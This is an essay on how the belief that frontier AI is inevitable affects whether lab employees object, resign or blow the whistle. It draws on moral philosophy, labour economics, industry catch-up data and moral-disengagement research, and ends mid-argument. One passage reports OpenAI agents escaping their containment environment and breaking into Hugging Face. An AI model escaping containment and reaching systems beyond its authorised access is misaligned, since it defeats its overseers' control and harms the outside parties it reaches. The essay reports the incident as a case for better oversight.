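# How inevitability beliefs shape whether AI lab employees act on their safety concerns

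## What the belief says and which choices it affects

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many researchers at these companies say that the technology could end in catastrophe, but they continue to build it. When asked why, a good number say that if they stopped, someone else would carry on. The inevitability belief is a more general version of this reason. It holds that someone will build a technology whatever any one person or company does.

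Senior people at these companies share the worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model yet, when Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his warning. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In June 2025, Elon Musk bluntly stated the reason for carrying on. After years of "dragging my feet", he said, he had realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and he would rather take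 part than watch.

### Three claims in one sentence

"If I don't do it, someone else will" can mean that someone will build the technology, that someone else will take my job, or that my objection will change nothing. People easily switch between these claims because all three seem to support carrying on, but each needs its own evidence.

Whether someone will build the technology depends on how many companies and states have the money, chips and skill, and on whether anything could stop them all. Whether someone else will take an employee's job depends on hiring. The extent to which someone else would do the work that a person declines to do is usually called replaceability. Whether an employee's objection will change anything depends on who hears it and what they can do about it. Researchers who study why employees keep quiet use "futility" for the expectation that objecting won't change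 anything.

Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. A company may fill an engineer's post within a month even though the technology is not inevitable, because a treaty could stop her successor along with everyone else. A company may also be unable to replace a researcher, while a rival still builds the technology without either of them. This is plausible at the top of the field. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about the culture of AI companies, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that labs offer pay packages of $100 million because so few people have that much influence on the work. And an objection to how a company tests its models, for example, can succeed even if both of the other claims are true.

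Replacement also happens at two levels, since a new hire can replace a researcher and a competitor can replace a company. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online essay that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger and reasons that OpenAI would go ahead without them, and then adds that Google would go ahead without OpenAI. Someone can be right that a new hire would replace them but wrong that a competitor would replace their company.

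The inevitability belief is a view about what will happen, not about right and wrong. People use the replacement excuse when they infer from this belief that they are justified in doing something they think is wrong, because someone else would do it anyway. A person can hold the belief and reject the excuse, as a soldier might who is sure that a village will be burned but still refuses to set fire to it.

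### What a worried employee can do

The mildest course is internal dissent, which means openly raising disagreement with the people who made a decision in order to persuade them. Refusal means declining to do a particular piece of work. It keeps the employee from contributing to that work, and it can slow a project if the employee's skill is scarce or enough colleagues also refuse.

Resignation is the most complete form of refusal. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, describes the choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's contrast between "exit" and "voice". Employees who stay keep access and influence, while those who leave can speak publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Umoh adds that the longer someone has worked on a system they later call dangerous, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether they are acting on principle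 or seeking absolution.

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A whistleblower does not have to persuade the managers responsible, because a board, a regulator or a court may be able to overrule them.

Employees can address a wider audience with a public statement. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 people had signed by September. The signatories did not ask their own employers to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.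 A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does.

The three claims weaken the case for some of these courses more than others. "Someone else will take my job" is an argument against refusing or resigning, at least when the aim is to slow the work. It has little force against whistleblowing, which matters for the information it reveals, because a replacement might not have that information or might not pass it on. It has almost no force against appealing to governments, which could bind the replacement and the competitor too.

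### Two conditions for making a difference

An employee's action reduces a danger only if the company changes course because of it (the company condition) and that change matters while other companies continue (the industry condition). An employee who doubts the company condition needs managers who listen, or an authority above them, while one who doubts the industry condition needs the other companies to change course too.

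Suppose a researcher thinks her objection has a one in twenty chance of making her company abandon a dangerous line of work, and that this would remove a hundredth of the risk because four rivals would continue. By her estimate, objecting would remove one two-thousandth of the risk on average. These numbers are invented, but the expected reduction is always the product of the two factors, so it is close to zero if either of them is.

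One objection she might raise is that nobody should build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because nobody knows how to control it. If she is right, the danger is the same whichever company builds it. If her company agreed and shut down, the world would gain only the time the next company needs to catch up and whatever example the shutdown set. The value of acting on this objection therefore depends almost entirely on the industry condition.

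In the other, she finds that a colleague has falsified the results of a safety test, so the company is about to sell a model that helps users make weapons as one that does not. If her report leads the company to rerun the test and hold the model back, it prevents the harm from that model, almost regardless of what rivals do. If she has the same one in twenty chance of being heard, and a correction removes nearly all of the harm from the false result, her report can be expected to prevent about a hundred times as large a share of the harm it addresses as her objection to building at all. Competition still matters somewhat. A determined user might find another company's model with the same flaw, and the race may be why someone faked the test. But even if someone else would build such a model, that is no reason to ignore a false test result for this one.

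Most real concerns fall between these two, and many are closer to the false test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. If an employee had pointed out the weak containment beforehand, OpenAI could have acted on the warning without any other company. A company can also fix weak security, thin monitoring and a rushed evaluation on its own, though each fix may slow it down in the race.

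The respectable form of the inevitability belief is doubt that the rest of the industry would slow down too, and the companies' leaders share this doubt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an emerging consensus that progress may soon require a slowdown and that no lab can slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if all stopped. Umoh noted that the limits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 depend on coordination across the industry. The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and each country as under pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

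Even a small chance of making a difference can matter. Suppose the researcher whose objection removes one two-thousandth of the risk shares Nanda's estimate of 10%. Her objection would lower the chance of extinction by one in twenty thousand, an expected saving of 400,000 lives with some eight billion people alive. The arithmetic is open to dispute, and many people distrust reasoning from tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. But someone who takes the 10% seriously can conclude "it makes no difference what I do" from "my company is one of five" only by claiming that the effect is almost exactly zero.

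The belief also affects people in ways that have little to do with calculation. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people switch off guilt about acts that break their own standards, and the thought that the outcome was coming anyway is well suited to switching off that guilt. Organisational silence is employees' widespread withholding of concerns from people who could act on them. Some keep quiet because they fear punishment, others because they expect nothing to come of speaking. An employee who has concluded that no objection to building can matter may stop raising objections that could make a difference.

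### How common the belief is

Sun offers the closest look inside the frontier developers. She held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers, some of them friends and acquaintances and some strangers, and asked how they saw AI's effect on the world. When they described serious risks, she asked why they were building it and whether that felt dissonant. Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours on 4 June 2026, lists the motives that came up as optimism, techno-determinism and the wish to secure one's own future.

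Sun thought that optimism was probably the most common attitude. Researchers told her that AI could end disease and make goods cheap, and that this was worth a painful transition. She also encountered "a pretty broad sense of techno-determinism", the view that the path of technology is already set, which she paraphrased as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." She said a researcher at Anthropic might be seriously worried and still reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would stay in the race if Anthropic left. People who reasoned this way also tended to think that they could at least make the product safer from the inside, and that they might as well have a financial stake in whatever was coming.

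A researcher can believe both that someone will inevitably build the technology and that how they build it is still open. But a researcher who takes the job to make the product safer, believing that one person can influence how the company builds it, cannot consistently claim that one person's objections on that subject are useless.

These interviews are weak evidence of how common the belief is. Sun doesn't say how many people she interviewed or what share held each view. The remarks were off the record, so nobody can check them, and the people one journalist in San Francisco knows or can reach are not a representative sample. When Qureshi suggested that some of this talk might be posturing, Sun agreed that was a fair point but said such ideas were visibly shaping where young people chose to work.

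The largest survey with a question on inevitability had many respondents, but few of them worked at AI labs. It was sent in June and July 2024 to 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 51% agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most tasks, but the survey did not define it. The team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings.

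Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, though only 5% did so, against 1% of those who thought it not inevitable. So in this sample the belief goes mostly with enthusiasm, and the people at the centre of the puzzle, who hold the belief and worry about safety, are rare. The direction of influence is unclear. The belief may make speed look harmless, or people who are keen on AGI may be quicker to think it certain. Two thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. Half of all respondents called AGI inevitable, so at least one in six must hold both views, which is some evidence that the belief does not automatically remove a sense of responsibility.

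The 51% figure is weak evidence of what employees of frontier developers believe. Only 7.6% of those invited responded, and 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organisations, which leaves fewer than a thousand people in industry and government combined. As Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out, the answers predate reasoning models, and the question set no timescale, so someone who expects AGI in 2150 could agree. Most importantly, the question covered only whether someone will build the technology, not whether a colleague would take over a respondent's work or whether the respondent's objection would change anything.

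Other studies measure concern about AI rather than belief that its development is inevitable. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier developers and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Wanting a slowdown is separate from thinking it feasible, so a person can favour one and still be certain that it will never come.

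These answers may also not reveal researchers' actual motives. *Making Sense of the Death Race* accepts that the inevitability argument plays a part, but gives more weight to a culture used to extreme risk, optimism about untested plans, and people's failure to feel what they say they believe. As evidence, it notes that engineers now often say China would build the technology first, which is not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. The essay presents its account of motives as a guess. Sun's interviews cannot settle the matter, because she collected the reasons researchers were willing to give her.

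## Is it true that someone else would build it?

"Someone else would build it" is a prediction that can be wrong, whatever a researcher's motives. Philosophers argued about a version of it fifty years ago, about work on chemical weapons.

### The chemist's job

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart, imagined George, a new doctor of chemistry who is in poor health and can't find work. He has small children, and his wife has to work, which strains the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he is against chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will still be there if George refuses, and that the job will then go to a contemporary with no such scruples, who will probably push the research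 with more zeal.

If the right act is always the one with the best overall consequences, as utilitarians hold, George should take the job. Williams doubted that this was right, or at least that it was obviously right, because utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. A utilitarian might hope to justify refusing the job by counting George's later misery or the example he sets to others. Williams replied that if taking the job really is best, George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards and deserves little weight, and that George is too obscure for his example to matter.

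Williams invented George, so he could stipulate that a replacement would certainly take the job and would certainly be worse. A real George would have only the older man's word for either. George's obscurity also fits frontier AI poorly, because journalists write about researchers who leave over safety, as they did about Jacob Coxon.

Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". People who say this sometimes mean only that their act makes a tiny difference, and Glover thought that claim much weaker than it sounds. The size of a problem often makes a small contribution look as if it doesn't matter. A donor who saves one person from a famine has still saved a life, even though the famine continues.

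Other contributions are too small for anyone to notice. Glover's example is a person who runs a heater during a power shortage and so lengthens everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. To show that such effects still count, he described a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits then have moral doubts, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can detect the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, and he called this the principle of divisibility.

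The principle doesn't show that every small share is wrong. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics class, includes a student's objection that everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog but nobody adds much, so a share above zero may still be too small to condemn. That objection is fair for smog but much less reassuring when the total harm might be human extinction.

Glover distinguished elections from blackouts. One vote changes nothing unless it tips the result, whereas each heater in use makes a blackout slightly longer. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which of these it resembles. Someone who asks only whether anyone will ever build superintelligence is treating AI like an election whose result is already settled. But if it matters how soon superintelligence arrives and how carefully people build it, AI is more like the blackout, and small contributions add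 up.

That leaves the older chemist's claim that refusing makes no difference. Glover did not think the question "what if everyone did that?" could answer it. An accurate description of George's act has to include the fact that someone else would step in, and with that fact included, the question leads to the same answer as before. Glover put more trust in arguments about side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can do useful research instead, whereas his replacement probably would not have chosen work for its usefulness. A refusal on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it leaves the refuser free to criticise that work without looking hypocritical. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep up a constant deception, which may spread to the rest of his life.

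Side effects can also reinforce themselves. Glover called these cases spirals and gave the example of a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and so causes more sales. Resignations might work the same way, though Glover admitted that people can rarely tell in advance where a spiral begins. He also admitted that other considerations can outweigh side effects, so an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects may, on balance, have good reasons to accept the job.

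Derek Parfit challenged the inference that an act isn't wrong if the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that were a defence, neither would have done wrong, though together they murdered him. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. The set consists of the acts of the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

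This reasoning applies well to companies. If five developers are building the same dangerous system and any one of them would be enough to cause the disaster, they are in the position of the gunmen. The reasoning applies less well to hiring, because only one chemist does George's research. The rival who would have taken the post has done nothing yet, so the group that could have prevented the harm includes people who never acted. By Parfit's standard, "Google is building it too" is therefore a worse defence than "they would have hired someone else". Neither Parfit nor Glover thought that calling an act wrong would make the outcome avoidable. How far one person can change the outcome is a factual question.

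### How much of a worker the market replaces

As a first estimate from textbook economics, when a worker leaves a labour market, employers compete for the remaining workers and pay rises a little. The higher pay attracts some people who were not willing to do the job before, and it leads some employers to hire fewer people.

Let *s* be the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1%. Let *d* be the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which the number of workers that employers want shrinks when pay rises by 1%. One worker withdraws, and employers are one worker short. Pay then rises until the gap closes. For every *s* parts of the gap that new entrants fill, employers close *d* parts by cutting posts, so total employment ends up lower by

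*d* / (*s* + *d*)

of a worker. Suppose that workers respond strongly to pay and employers hardly respond, with *s* = 2 and *d* = 0.5. Employment falls by 0.5/2.5, or 0.2 of a worker, so the market replaces four fifths of the person who left. With *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 1.5, employment falls by 1.5/2, or 0.75 of a worker, and the market replaces only a quarter. These values are illustrations. Nobody should read them as measurements of the market for AI researchers.

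Replacement is complete only if *d* is zero, meaning employers want a fixed number of workers at any wage, or *s* is infinite, meaning any number of people will do the job at the going rate. "Someone else will take my job" is therefore usually an approximation, and can be a poor one. How poor depends on the ratio of the two elasticities, not on scarcity alone. If both are as low as 0.1, employment falls by half a worker for each person who withdraws. The pay packages of $100 million point to a small *s*, but companies that will pay such sums rather than leave a post empty also have a small *d*.

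The formula is also right only if workers are interchangeable, and the top researchers in this field may not be. Alec Radford led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. If he had done something else that year, a colleague might have had the same idea within a month, or the field might have developed differently for years, and there is no way to test which would have happened.

Headcount is also a crude measure of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A company in that position may replace a departing researcher with computing power and lose no speed. This possibility supports the inevitability belief, and that support probably gets stronger every month. It applies less to the people who check the AI's work, if the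 company cannot automate their judgement.

Several other omissions point the opposite way. A new hire takes months to find and more months to become useful, and that delay can matter even if the replacement eventually does the job just as well. The new hire also leaves a gap somewhere else, perhaps at a rival or in a university safety group. The formula leaves out what the leaver does next and what others learn from the resignation. Colleagues, reporters and legislators can see that someone with inside knowledge thought the danger serious enough to give up a fortune, and hiring a replacement doesn't erase that information.

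Another omission, the one that troubles worried employees most, is that the people who leave over safety are those who care about it, and their replacements may care less. This is the older chemist's second point, about the rival with more zeal, and whole companies now rely on the same argument.

### "Better us than someone less careful"

Amodei has made the case for a safety-minded company at the frontier. In September 2026 he wrote that holding back would deny people the benefits of AI or leave the technology to "authoritarian powers", that rushing would be reckless, and that Anthropic had looked for a middle way.

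Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained how the middle way is supposed to lower the danger. He argues that the odds depend on how carefully companies train models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, and he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. A careful company can publish safety techniques for others to adopt. Its practices can also attract talented people, which pushes competitors to copy those practices, a dynamic he calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

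Amodei insists that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Some of his defenders think it does. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), described Anthropic's aim as developing AI safely before someone else can do it unsafely. He argued that if things have roughly an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

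In Dearnaley's numbers, the chance of disaster is 20% if Anthropic gets there first and 40% if another company does. Anthropic's presence in the race removes 20 points of risk only if Anthropic is sure to be first. Suppose four companies, including Anthropic, are equally likely to get there first, and that the risk depends only on which one does. The chance of disaster is then 35% with Anthropic in the race (a quarter of 20% plus three quarters of 40%) and 40% without it. So Anthropic's presence removes 5 points of risk, provided that it changes nothing else.

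The main objection is that a strong fourth competitor speeds up the others. It brings in money and talent, releases products they must match, and shows them which ideas work. If the extra haste makes the race 5 points more dangerous for every company in it, the benefit in this example is gone. Amodei acknowledges this effect, writing that his race to the top works better from the front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or large parts of its lead. He says it has handled the tension imperfectly but that its record vindicates the strategy overall.

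Amodei has more reason than anyone to reach that verdict. His story about recruits is plausible, and some practices do seem to be spreading. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, outside testers with access much like an employee's, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. But people can see a practice spread and trace it to the company that started it, while the speed that company adds to the race is spread across everyone and can't be traced to anyone. This kind of evidence will therefore tend to make the strategy look better than it is.

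Nearly everyone can also argue that someone less careful would build it. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI five years later, intending to be more careful. Musk then started xAI in 2023. Each founder could say that the technology was coming and that a better company should be at the front, and each new company gave the next founder another competitor to cite. The argument also requires judging other people's characters, and people tend to make such judgements in their own favour.

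Sometimes the feared rival isn't building the technology. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he was afraid that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their attempt. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, though their original reason, which had been a good one, no longer held. The United States tested a bomb the following July.

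Today's equivalent is China. *Making Sense of the Death Race* proposes as a test of sincerity that people who thought both outcomes would be horrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Amodei has done so, since the last step of his September plan is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, but he still thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, as slowly as possible without losing. Both positions depend on what China would do, and Amodei treats that as a reason to carry on in the meantime. Lifland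 thinks nobody has properly tried to find out what China would do.

Some critics refuse to compare the risks at all. Glover discussed a principle he took from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. An engineer who applies it to AI will not help to build something that might kill everybody, however careful the employer. Glover admired people who live this way but thought the principle could be self-regarding, because others may suffer so that the engineer can avoid taking part in a wrong. But refusing is self-indulgent only if it makes things worse for others, which is the point in dispute.

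Amodei does not treat inevitability as a complete justification for building AI. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If rivals were certain to carry on, stopping would achieve little, so his promise to stop must have another basis, such as the example it would set or a belief that building unsafe AI is wrong even if others will do it.

### How fast rivals catch up

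The quickest way to test the claim that someone else would build it is to measure how long others take to catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each major release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. Most were two to six months behind at launch. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

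The gaps between companies with closed models are even smaller. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If one of them disappeared, the public frontier would probably be delayed by weeks or months. This is good evidence for the inevitability belief at the level of companies, with two qualifications.

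Raschka compares public releases, and he notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The time between one company's discovery and another's could be longer than his figures suggest.

Followers catch up partly by learning from leaders. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, came out in January 2025. By Raschka's count it was 130 days behind, which is the time since OpenAI had released o1-preview and shown that this kind of training worked. Followers also train their own models on the leaders' outputs, a technique called distillation. Dearnaley thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. If he is right, the lag has been short partly because followers could copy the leaders. Without a leader to copy, the runner-up might need much longer than 130 days to get to the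 same place, so the belief that rivals would have built it anyway is less true than the short lag makes it look.

In November 2026 Anthropic tried slowing down alone. Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland reported that his group's model of AI progress estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which the group thought was slightly too low.

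Lifland attributes the small gain from the six-week delay, two or three days, to Anthropic continuing its research and development while the training run was delayed, not to rivals filling the gap. Much of the delay's effect may therefore have been lost inside Anthropic, whatever other companies did. Commenters under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it was a real pause, since the company might have finished one round of pretraining and been due to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. One replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing, somebody inside would blow the whistle.

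Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in its own capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping up a 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by a median of two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay isn't longer because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

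| Measure, if kept up | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before research use | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait before research use | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days |
| 60-day wait before research use | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days |

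All these figures come from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, and they could be very wrong. Still, they suggest that how much a company can slow AI development depends heavily on what it does, and that a modest rule applied to every new model can cause more delay than a one-off pause three times as long. If rivals ignored the rule, much of the delay would be lost once they overtook the company that followed it.

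The value of a few weeks or months depends on how people use them. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If the benefit were proportional to the time, three months would provide an eighth to a quarter of it. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which makes a few months worth less and an international agreement worth more.

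### Technologies that people held back

Reproductive cloning is the usual counterexample to the belief that someone will always build a powerful technology once it could be profitable. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and a team in China cloned monkeys in 2018, but no one has credibly reported cloning a person. Many countries forbid it, though law can't be the whole explanation, because the United States Congress debated a ban several times without enacting one. Doctors and scientists also overwhelmingly regard human cloning as dangerous and wrong, and few people want it enough to pay for the attempt.

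Gene editing shows the same restraint, although one researcher broke it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. His colleagues condemned him, a court sent him to prison for three years, and his breach did not start a race.

AI Impacts, a research group, has studied cases of this kind, which it calls "resisted technological temptations". These are technologies that some people had strong incentives to develop or use, but avoided or approached with unusual caution. Its case studies cover nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In December 2022, Katja Grace, one of the group's founders, used a longer list that included cloning and the genetic modification of humans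 to argue that slowing AI was less hopeless than many people in the field assumed.

Restraint was more widespread in some of the cases than in others. Germany and Italy shut down their nuclear power stations, while France and China kept theirs. During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies won approval for vaccines without deliberately infecting trial participants, although advocates of doing so argued that it could save time. Almost every country showed this caution, without a treaty. The cases show that technologies aren't always inevitable, but they can't show how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts picked them for the restraint they show.

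Restraint is harder with AI than with human cloning, which brings little revenue and no military advantage. Frontier models bring a great deal of both, and a country that holds back can see its rivals gaining. But only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on specialised chips. Governments already control exports of those chips, and Amodei's plan relies on those controls. Anyone trying to hold AI back would have fewer organisations to persuade than an opponent of gene editing, though each company would have far more to lose than a gene-editing laboratory.

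Biological weapons are the closest match to George's laboratory. In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist working at the American arms control agency, concluded that the United States should give them up. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he only had to reach "the person who could stop it", the President. He wrote papers and talked to a lot of people, but at first not much happened. In 1969 President Nixon renounced the weapons, and three years later governments agreed on a treaty banning them.

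Meselson succeeded by going to a president, whose decision would also bind any biologist who might have replaced him, rather than by declining a job. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, did not bind other contractors, and they took over the work. Conditional commitments, promises to act if enough others do the same, are an attempt to bind potential replacements without a president's decision.

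But the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people. An American scientist who predicted in 1969 that the other side would keep building these weapons would have been right, but wrong to conclude that the United States had to build them too, since it stayed out and did not suffer for it. The treaty had no inspectors, which made cheating easy. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step in making any commitment to slow down AI development verifiable.

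## How the belief works as an excuse

A researcher who knows that rivals are only months behind can use that fact to predict what would happen if she resigned. She can also use it to feel better about staying, even if the prediction is wrong. The second use is an example of what Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. He thought that people who suppress guilt this way usually keep their moral standards and can feel as guilty as ever about other kinds of acts.

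### What Bandura described

Bandura listed eight ways of switching off guilt, and "someone will build it anyway" can work in four of them: displacing responsibility onto someone else, diffusing it through a group, comparing the act with something worse, and justifying it by a worthy aim. The other four have little to do with inevitability: giving a harmful act a harmless name, playing down its consequences, regarding the victims as less than human, and blaming the victims.

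Bandura's account of displaced responsibility mostly concerns subordinates who carry out orders and hold their boss responsible for what they do. An engineer can shift responsibility to her chief executive in this way. The inevitability belief lets the chief executive shift it too, by attributing the lab's decisions to the race, and then nobody at any level feels responsible.

People also feel less responsible when many of them share a task. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, students had to punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which they wrongly believed were real. They chose stronger shocks when they thought the machine would deliver the average of several people's choices. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, so this applies to them even without the inevitability belief. The belief enlarges the group further to include people at rival companies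 and people not yet hired.

Advantageous comparison is the argument that a less careful rival would do the work instead. When members of parliament wanted to suspend British arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016, Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would fill the gap with "nothing like the same compunctions". Moral justification goes further and presents the work as a service. Researchers told Jasmine Sun, for example, that they could at least make the product safer from the inside. This justification depends on the belief in inevitability, since nobody would need to join a project to make it safer if it would not exist without them.

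Any of these arguments may be correct. Bandura's term refers to a thought's effect on a person's guilt, and a true thought can ease guilt just as a false one can. Showing that an argument comforts the person who makes it therefore doesn't refute it.

Babatunde Ogunfowora and three colleagues pooled the workplace research on moral disengagement in a 2022 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. Employees who scored higher on moral disengagement also committed more misconduct. As Bandura's account predicts, they were less likely to notice the moral side of a choice, judged wrongdoing less harshly, and expected to feel less guilt about it. Yet they reported more guilt and shame after misconduct, which suggests that the excuses work better before the act than after it. Much of this research relies on questionnaires, so it can't show whether disengagement causes misconduct or people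 adopt the excuses after misbehaving. The questionnaires also measure a general readiness to excuse harm rather than the specific excuse "someone else will do it", which economists have used experiments to isolate.

### Eight people and eight mice

In the main experiment in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), 252 people, mostly Bonn undergraduates, could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. Before choosing, they watched a video of mice being gassed to death. They learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that breeders would normally have killed.

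Some participants chose alone between €10 and the life of one mouse. Others chose simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake, and all eight mice died if anyone in the group took the money. Each person who took the money received €10, whatever the others did. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took it, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, even though each group member's choice might have killed eight mice. Every group had at least one member who took the money, so all the groups' mice died.

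The economists also worked out how a person who cares only about outcomes should choose. Count the €10 as one unit of value. Let *c* be how bad the death of the mice is for this person, in the same units, and let *p* be the chance that the other seven all refuse the money, which makes the person pivotal. Taking the money gives her 1 − *c*. Refusing gives her 0 if the others refuse too and −*c* if they don't, an average of −(1 − *p*)*c*. She should therefore take the money whenever

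*c* ≤ 1/*p*.

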